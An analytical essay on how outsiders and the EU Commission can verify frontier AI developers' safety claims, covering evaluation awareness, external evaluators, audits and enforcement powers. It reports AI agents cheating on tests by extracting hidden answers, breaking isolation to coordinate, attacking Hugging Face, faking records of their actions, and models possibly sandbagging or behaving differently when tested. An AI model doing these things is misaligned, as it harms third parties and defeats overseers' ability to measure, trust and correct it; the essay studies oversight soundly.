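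Some evidence suggests that awareness does affect behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering the internal activity linked to awareness changed models' safety-related behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In that work, training against scheming reduced the models' covert behaviour but also made them more aware of their situation. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests.

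Testers can count how often a model writes that it suspects it is being tested, and the figures vary widely. *The Evaluation Differential* cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which gives roughly 9% of transcripts in one evaluation. For the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, Li and colleagues report a rise from 20% to 80% during training. A low count isn't very reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

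A model that recognizes a test may look more dangerous than it is, or safer. Anthropic built a simulated copy of one of its incidents and found that Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the real one, took severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might hold back from attacking a real system, or they might mistake it for a simulation, as earlier models had apparently done. Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world, and a regulator who saw only the 30% figure would need to know why.

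The Code requires developers to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Li and colleagues recommend publishing test results alongside scores for how well the model recognises that it is being tested. These awareness scores would help readers decide how far to trust each result. But the method assumes that the model answers honestly when asked whether it is looking at a test, so a deceptive model could distort these scores too.

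Good behaviour may also become harder to interpret. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, which it found somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. A future model that misbehaved much less might be safer, or might have learned to evade detection. METR believes a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot distinguish the two, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

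### When the score depends on the tester

A score may also be too low because the testers did not bring out everything the model can do, a problem called under-elicitation. The Code requires testers to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as potential misusers could, and suggests that most evaluations need at least 20 business days. Testers must also have the resources to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores.

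In the awareness study, Li and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 records from two benchmarks, one of programming tasks and one of office work. The model classed at most 5% of the records as tests when asked about the motivation behind the exchanges, but more than 89% when asked where the records came from. A developer that had asked only about motivation could have truthfully reported that the model hardly ever recognised these benchmarks as tests. Outsiders who repeated the test with the same question would have confirmed that report, and could have found the mistake only if they were free to ask a different question.

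Scoring can matter even more. METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR estimates it from over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol this way and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

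METR calculated the result in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

All three figures come from the same model and the same runs. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. That is why the middle estimate is so uncertain, with an upper limit of more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

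The best scoring rule depends partly on the question. An employer who wants to know whether the model can do a job honestly should count cheating as failure. A regulator worried about hacking may reasonably see a successful exploit as a sign of ability, although it doesn't show that the model could have done the original task. Suppose a developer's Framework set the threshold for its next risk tier at 40 hours on this measure. The model would fall below the threshold under METR's standard rule and above it under the other two. The developer could truthfully report any of the three figures, and a reader who didn't know the scoring rule would have no reason to suspect that the others existed. The Code requires a Model Report to describe how the company scored each evaluation, but not to give the results under other rules.

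METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

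## What independent evaluators and auditors can check

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol was a model evaluation, in which outsiders run tasks to find out what a model can do and how it behaves. Evaluators mainly need access to the model. An auditor checks whether a company does what it claims, for instance whether it followed its own procedure before a release, and needs access to records and staff. An investigator reconstructs a single incident to look for its causes, and needs access to logs from the time of the incident and preferably the models involved.

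The European Commission's Code relies on outsiders mostly for model evaluations. Its requirement for external security reviews is weak, and it calls for other outside checks on how a company manages risk only "as appropriate". Developers also investigate their own serious incidents.

### Who counts as independent

Under the Code, an "independent external" evaluator has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer, its subsidiaries or its associates. The developer also must not control the evaluator's conclusions or recommendations, and contracts and conflict-of-interest policies should protect against such control.

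It is debatable whether an evaluator paid by the developer can meet this definition. Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first "embedded" evaluator, one that works inside the company. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will fund the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. The definition allows payment but rules out dependence. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but a small evaluator that earned most of its income from Anthropic might not survive losing it. The joint business is the bigger problem, because a harsh evaluation could damage a venture Accenture shares with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.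 The Code has no such rule and calls only for "suitable" conflict-of-interest policies.

METR takes no payment but can't see unreleased models or internal records unless a developer gives it access. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR admits that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders again affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims. The AI Office is unlikely to treat such reliance on goodwill as "operational dependence", because that reading would disqualify nearly everyone who tests unreleased models.

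Government institutes are financially independent of developers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, have both tested models before release, but they did so by agreement with developers, so they too have a reason to stay on good terms with them. An institute's own government may also put pressure on it, for example if ministers want a developer to invest in the country. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence, whereas the Code's definition covers only dependence on the developer.

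The definition covers how evaluators reach their conclusions but not whether they may publish them, so an evaluator that needs the developer's permission to publish could still count as independent. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR let the four participating companies approve which non-public evidence it disclosed but gave them no editorial control.

### External tests before release

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires a developer to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own tests. A developer is exempt if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, the developer must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

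A developer could abuse the second exception by publishing a call with terms that no serious evaluator would accept. The Code requires developers to give evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources, so the AI Office would have grounds to object. The Office should ask to see the terms as well as proof that the call took place.

To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and proper information security, and they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. The Code suggests that evaluators can show expertise through a relevant doctorate, a widely used test method they developed, or three years' work in the field. Where appropriate, evaluators also get access to the model's reasoning traces (the text in which it works through a problem), its internal activity, and the version with the fewest safeguards.

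A 20-day call for evaluators, followed by the 20 business days that the Code suggests for most evaluations, takes eight weeks, not counting the time needed to choose an evaluator and agree a contract. A developer that starts looking a month before launch is therefore too late.

The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise it could learn the test questions and prepare its next model for them.

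### Access and publication after release

Measure 3.5 covers models already on sale. Unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to three things:

- the most capable version on the market for the risk in question;
- that version's reasoning traces, if available;
- the matching version with the fewest safeguards.

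The developer chooses the evaluators but must publish its selection criteria. It may use their results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and may not train its models on their test runs without express permission.

It also promises not to retaliate through legal action or technical means, such as closing an evaluator's account. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing flaws. That procedure cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, after the developer learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk.

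The rules on retaliation and the 30-day limit appear only in Measure 3.5, so evaluators who test a model before release have to negotiate similar protection in their contracts. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes one contract that lets a developer bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without its consent. Evaluators who could warn the public before launch therefore have a weaker right to do so than those covered by Measure 3.5. The AI Office is better informed than the public because the Model Report must describe the evaluators' access and resources. The evaluators may also send that description directly to the Office.

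### What each kind of access can confirm

| Access | What an outsider can confirm | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | How the model on sale responds to particular requests | Whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter |
| Special online access, with several versions, filters off and reasoning traces | What the model can do if its safeguards fail, and how much the filters block | Abilities that only further training would bring out |
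| Model internals, including the right to retrain the model | More about whether the model hides abilities during tests, and whether the tested model is the one on sale | How the company uses the model and decides what to release |
| Internal records and staff | Whether the company ran the tests it reported and followed its own rules | Anything missing from the records, if staff don't mention it |

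According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators had only the first kind at the end of 2025. A few projects with government institutes had also included reasoning traces or internal documents. AISI, Anthropic and the open-source project OpenMined have also tried running evaluations inside protected hardware, so that neither side has to reveal its secrets to the other. So far they have done this only with small systems that aren't in commercial use.

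An auditor with deep access to one model can still get a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", which can happen, for example, when the company has riskier models that the auditor never saw or changes a model's tools and filters after the audit. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of OpenAI's unreleased research model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a perfect evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch would not have covered the research model.

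### METR's investigation at OpenAI

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's premises investigating the Hugging Face attack. They first visited for two days at the end of July 2026, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August.

On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this evidence was incomplete, OpenAI provided another 1,196, some of which overlapped with the first set. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

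They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, whereas early reports said they were looking for the answers. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also faked parts of the record of their actions. All the fakes METR found were small experiments, but it can't rule out having missed subtler ones.

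METR tested whether its evidence was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcripts of the agents that had sent them. It estimated from this that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Both sets of records came from OpenAI, so the check would not have caught an agent missing from both. The check was still much better than accepting OpenAI's selection without testing it.

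The three investigators had six days, or at most 18 working days between them, to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They therefore left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. METR found that the model often interpreted the agents' behavior too charitably. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's attempt to change Hugging Face's code was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol lied in its analysis, but isn't confident that METR would have noticed if it had.

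METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, longer than the one Fortune reported, although nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had compromised its systems, or whether its repairs were adequate. METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not set out to confirm it. The AI Office could use METR's findings to check what OpenAI told it about the chain of events, but not about the extent of the breach.

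The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a thorough investigation needs: complete transcripts, staff interviews, the ability to run every model involved, and a way to search the training data for similar behaviour. METR got most of the transcripts and could question staff. It could not run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated, and the agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. METR could therefore describe in detail what the agents did, but could explain much less about why OpenAI's training had produced this behaviour.

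### Reviewing a developer's own argument

A reviewer can also judge whether the evidence in a developer's risk report supports its conclusions. METR did this for the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. These objections to Anthropic's reasoning don't establish that the risk was high. Anthropic's report covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so neither it nor METR's review applied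 to the stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

METR was less critical of another Anthropic report. Its March 2026 review found the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 to be low, according to PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*, an automatically written summary. METR reached different verdicts on two Anthropic reports within two months, which is some evidence that it doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic submits. But Anthropic was unusually willing to be reviewed. It took part in five of the six most recent projects on METR's *Featured Research* page, which date from October 2025 to August 2026.

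### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would cover a company's models, computing hardware and decision-making. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence readers should place in an audit. The costs below are their rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors could find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
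| AAL-2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Careless safety work; selective reporting of test results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that also compromises the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

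At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's word for what they can't test. At AAL-2, they gather most of the evidence themselves, for instance by repeating some of the company's evaluations and interviewing staff in several departments. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's first review of an Anthropic sabotage report, from 2025, among the earliest AAL-1 audits.

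A $1 million audit would cost little more than 1% of what OpenAI reportedly spent on training GPT-4, so price is not a strong reason for a leading developer to refuse. Because audits go out of date, Brundage and colleagues suggest checking slow-changing matters such as safety culture once or twice a year, adding a review after each major release or incident, and monitoring the fastest-changing parts automatically. If a company withholds information without good reason, auditors should assume the worst, as financial auditors may do.

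### The September pledges and what followed

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. Embedded evaluators can follow a model's training as it happens and question the people who make the decisions, whereas traditional evaluators usually see a nearly finished model.

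The companies also promised freedom to publish. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". But Reuters' sources said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

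Anthropic announced its terms for METR's access on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted content.

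Anthropic plans three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says that it may expand SecureBio's rights after the review, and that it keeps approval rights over new evaluators while they learn how its models work. So far, METR can publish without Anthropic's editorial control, as Anthropic promised, but SecureBio cannot.

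On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine four claims, including that OpenAI's training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers, and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, but may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI describes the access as covering "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, which is less than an employee's access.

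Information from employees is particularly hard for evaluators to use. Apollo may not publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

Employees may also be reluctant to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and it isn't clear from the published facts who is right. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, interviews would be less useful, whatever the reason for the dismissals. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews.

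### Should audits be compulsory?

All these arrangements are voluntary, as is the White House accord under which leading American developers promised to use external auditors. A developer with something to hide can refuse an evaluation, narrow its questions or choose a more accommodating evaluator. A legal duty to admit an outside evaluator would rule out refusal and could restrict the other two options. It would also make evaluators such as METR less dependent on developers' goodwill, because they would not have to worry about being invited back.

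The most practical objection is that there aren't enough qualified auditors. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

A rough calculation suggests that this shortage could be overcome. Apollo's team at OpenAI will supply 24 person-months of work on one kind of risk. If each of five leading developers needed that much work on each of the Code's four risks, the total would be 480 person-months, or 40 people working full-time for a year. But these people need rare skills, and the developers want to hire them too. This is a good reason to start with the few most advanced companies and a modest level of assurance.

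Critics also point out that the tests are immature. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report in which AISI found that many tests of whether models secretly pursue their own aims relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led to exaggerated conclusions. If the law required auditors to certify models using such tests, a pass might mean very little. The objection applies much less to audits of a company's practices, because auditors need no new science to check whether staff answered security alerts within a day or whether a developer left an unwelcome result out of its report.

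Auditors also create security risks, because a spy could bribe or hack anyone with inside access. According to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality and keeps the most sensitive material from most of its staff. Testing itself can also be dangerous. After Claude models broke into real organisations during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic suspended external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic later resumed them with new requirements for outside testers. Such precautions seem more sensible than excluding outsiders, because a developer's own tests can go wrong in the same way, as OpenAI's did.

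Some precautions would worsen the shortage of evaluators. According to Reuters, the companies discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets with tolerable drawbacks if it applied only to individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would have prevented METR from working with Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time.

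Compulsory audits could also make evaluators more dependent on their clients. If the law required every developer to buy an audit but let it choose the auditor, audit firms would compete for the work, and those known for being strict might lose customers. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a public body to supervise the auditors. From AAL-3 upwards, they also want someone other than the audited company to pay. That condition should arguably apply at the lower levels too, since an auditor at AAL-1 has to take more of the company's claims on trust and has less evidence to help it resist pressure from the client.

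## What the Commission can demand, and how it has used its powers

Unlike METR and Apollo, which can examine only what a developer agrees to show them, the European Commission can demand documents and access to models, and fine a company that refuses. It has been able to do this since 2 August 2026, and it can use most of its powers before it formally accuses a company of anything.

### Dialogue

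The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. It held them throughout the first year of the rules, and the European Commission describes them as "a first tool of choice". If the talks aren't enough, the Office may use its formal powers.

The Act also provides for a "structured dialogue", which the Office may open before it requests information, asks for access to a model or requires a company to make changes. The Office can ask about internal tests and safeguards, but the Act sets no fine for declining to take part. During the dialogue, officials may notice that a company's explanations don't match its Model Report, but they can't make the company produce the records that would show which is correct.

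If a company offers during a dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission may make the offer legally binding.

### Requests for information

*Article 91* lets the European Commission demand the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, plus "any additional information" the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for any errors.

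A company's written reply is still self-reported, but the company can now be fined if the reply is false, even if the error was only negligent. Suppose Anthropic had answered a request by giving its July count of three incidents. The reply would have been incomplete, because a fourth came to light in August, and a fine would have depended on whether Anthropic had searched carelessly.

Records from the time of an event are better evidence than a new explanation because they predate the Commission's request. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff let the test continue. The Commission could demand the alert and the messages in which staff discussed it. These would help establish what OpenAI knew on that date. But the company searches its own files, so officials may not notice a missing record.

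Article 91 also covers only the provider of the model concerned. Hugging Face, the victim, and Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, may hold records that would confirm or contradict the developers' accounts. The Commission can ask them for help, but Article 91 doesn't oblige them to give it.

### "Simple" requests and decisions

The Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a partner at a firm that represents model providers in the EU (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The title is confusing because another part of the Act uses that term for a request that a company may ignore.

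Article 75a, which the Digital Omnibus added in July 2026, covers AI systems. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* distinguishes a simple request from one that the AI Office makes by decision, a formal legal act that the company can challenge in the Court of Justice.

| Request | Must the company answer? | What can lead to a fine |
|---|---|---|
| Simple request about an AI system | No | An incorrect or misleading answer |
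| Request by decision about an AI system | Yes | An incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer |
| Request about a general-purpose model, under Article 91 | Yes | Failure to answer, or an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer |

Article 91 makes no such distinction. It requires the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that doesn't. On that wording, a request to a model provider is binding even if it is titled a simple request. A law firm's article on Mondaq gives the same interpretation of the Act.

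The Commission may be more lenient in practice. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission can send a second request if a company doesn't answer the first, and that the company risks a fine if it ignores both. This resembles the two-step procedure for AI systems. But a company that ignored the first request would be taking a chance, because Article 91 doesn't require the Commission to send a second.

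### Alerts from the scientific panel

The scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts who advise the Office. Under Article 90, it can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a model. The alert can lead the Office to evaluate the model, but it doesn't oblige the developer to do anything. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own work.

An alert is useful because it lets specialists outside both the company and the Commission say that something looks wrong, such as when a published test result contradicts a developer's public claims. It doesn't verify the developer's report, and the specialists may know little about an unpublished Model Report unless the Commission shares it with them.

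### Evaluating a model

*Article 92* in the European Commission's text allows the Office to evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office may do this to investigate a systemic risk or, if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, to check whether a provider is complying with the Act. A company that answers a request for information vaguely therefore gives the Office a reason to test the model itself.

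Article 92 mentions access through an API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model, and access to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which lays down the procedure, goes much further. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it entered into force on 10 August. It lets the Commission demand:

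- the model's weights;
- access to the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while the model is running;
- every level of access to the model that the company gives its own employees.

The Commission can also specify how fast the connection must be, since a company could otherwise grant access that is too slow for a long test to be practical. It can tell the company to switch off any logging of the Commission's activity, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. This keeps the test questions secret but leaves the company without its own record of the test, so the Commission's testers need to keep one that can withstand a legal challenge.

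With such access, testers could repeat the evaluations in a Model Report under the same or different conditions. They could train the model further to look for hidden abilities, and check whether the model they tested is the one on sale. This would deal with many of the obstacles that outside evaluators face, though a model may still detect that it is being tested.

An evaluation can't establish what happened in the past. Testers could put GPT-5.6 Sol in a copy of the environment OpenAI's agents escaped from and count how often it tries to break out again. The result would help predict the model's behaviour, but it wouldn't show how many systems the agents entered in July or when OpenAI's staff found out. OpenAI's deactivated research model would be harder to test.

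The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, choosing them from the scientific panel, through an open call or by an ordinary public contract. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contract they had with the developer or any other model provider during at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo both have agreements with developers. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them, but it gives a developer grounds to object. Many of the people who know frontier models best learned about them under such agreements.

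### Orders and withdrawal

The Commission can also require a company to act. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern";
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

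The first item omits Article 55, although that article contains the duties on security and systemic risk. On this wording, the Commission would apparently have to evaluate the model first or restrict its sale to make a developer improve its protection against theft. It could also persuade the developer to commit to the improvement in a dialogue, or fine the company for breaching Article 55.

Under the procedural rules, the Commission can take interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, and the evidence suggests at first sight that the company has broken the Act.

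An order can require a company to fix a weakness, but it doesn't verify the fix. If the company reports that it has fixed the weakness, the Office needs another request or evaluation to check.

### Fines

*Article 101* allows the European Commission to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with a turnover above EUR 500 million. A developer with a turnover of EUR 20 billion could be fined up to EUR 600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of EUR 50 million, the limit would be EUR 15 million, or 30% of its turnover, although every fine must be proportionate.

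The Commission may fine a company that, intentionally or negligently, has:

- breached the relevant provisions of the Act;
- ignored a request for information or answered it wrongly;
- failed to carry out a measure under Article 93;
- refused access for an evaluation.

The maximum fine is the same for all four. A company with something serious to hide might therefore conclude that refusing to answer would cost it no more than admitting a breach. This would be risky, because the Commission could fine the company for refusing and later prove the breach by other means.

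Before it fines a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The company may also see the evidence against it, though other people's secrets are protected. When setting the fine, the Commission must take into account any commitments the company made under the Code of Practice. The company can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

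This is the most demanding check of a developer's report that the Act provides. The company has a strong incentive to challenge weak evidence, and judges can review the result. But the check covers only the points on which the Commission has brought a case, and it may come years after the model's release. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, including a request for information, restarts this period. The overall limit is ten years, not counting time in court.

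### Premises, staff and unreleased models

The Office can now carry out on-site inspections under Article 75a, which applies to AI systems. The power covers systems that run on a model from the same provider, which would include OpenAI's ChatGPT, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, with some exceptions. Neither the articles on general-purpose models nor their procedural rules contain an equivalent power.

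| What the Office may do | When it supervises an AI system | When it supervises a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Yes | Yes |
| Demand access for tests | Yes | Yes, including to weights |
| Enter offices in the EU | Yes, with a judge's permission where national law requires it | No such power |
| Question staff during an inspection | Yes | No such power |
| Order a company to keep data | Yes | No such power |

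The Commission can't enter OpenAI's offices to check whether the company met its Article 55 duties. It can invite employees to talk, but they may decline. It has no explicit power to order a developer to preserve logs or a deactivated model, though signatories of the Code have promised to keep their incident records for at least five years.

An inspection of an AI system might fill part of this gap. Article 75a lets officials use what they find only for the purposes of the Act, which include enforcing the duties of model providers. If officials found relevant records during a genuine inspection of ChatGPT, they could arguably use them in a case about the underlying model. The company would have good grounds to object if the product inspection was only a pretext. The inspection power covers only premises in the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic probably keep most of the relevant records in the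 United States.

It is less clear whether the Commission may test an unreleased model. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can, but Article 92 doesn't mention release. The answer depends on what the Act's exemption for research before release covers.

The Commission's case for authority over an unreleased model is strongest when a company is preparing to sell it. The company may already have notified the Commission of the model during training. The interim measures also include preventing a model "from being made available on the market", which would mean little if the Commission had no authority before the model was on sale, though those words could also refer to stopping further sales of a released model. The Commission's case is weak for a model that the company will never release.

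gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) quotes the recital behind the exemption, under which the Act applies once a model goes on the market, whatever research came before. The Commission can then demand the records of earlier tests, though it may not be able to inspect the laboratory before release.

### The August requests

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler. The Mondaq article gives 29 August, which can't be right because Euractiv and Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already described the requests on 26 August.

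Some requests concerned safety and security. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor the use of models on the market. She didn't name the recipients, but confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Other developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

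These questions cover some of the claims that are hardest to check from outside, but the replies can still help. A developer that claims to give evaluators generous access must now describe that access to the Commission, which can ask the evaluators whether the description is accurate. The reply on theft is harder to confirm because the Commission can't send inspectors to examine the developer's security, although it can ask for reports by outside reviewers and red teams.

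The other requests concerned copyright. The Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, after they had failed to publish the required summary of their training content or to answer informal questions. Borak gives more than 30 as the total for all the requests, so press reports aren't entirely consistent. Anyone can check whether a company has published a summary, which makes this part of the Act much easier to enforce than the safety duties.

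### The questions about the incidents

The next stage is harder to date. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems. Virkkunen spoke about the requests at a summit in Dublin shortly afterwards. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the Office had judged the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient.

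According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon in November that the companies had answered a first, general request and that the Office was analysing their replies. On 6 November, the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, instead dates the Commission's questions about the breaches to October.

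The November date is the best supported, because it comes from the commissioner responsible. It is less certain that the Commission sent a separate request in October. The subjects Virkkunen listed in Dublin, "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", were the same as in August, so some October reports may describe the August letters. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* counts two requests to each company. That count fits one general request and one about the incidents, but also one in October and one in November if neither company received a request in August.

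The November questions covered:

- how many incidents there had been, and which of them affected Europe;
- which models had behaved unexpectedly;
- how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices;
- reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The last two items come from a Commission spokesperson, whose account Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises.

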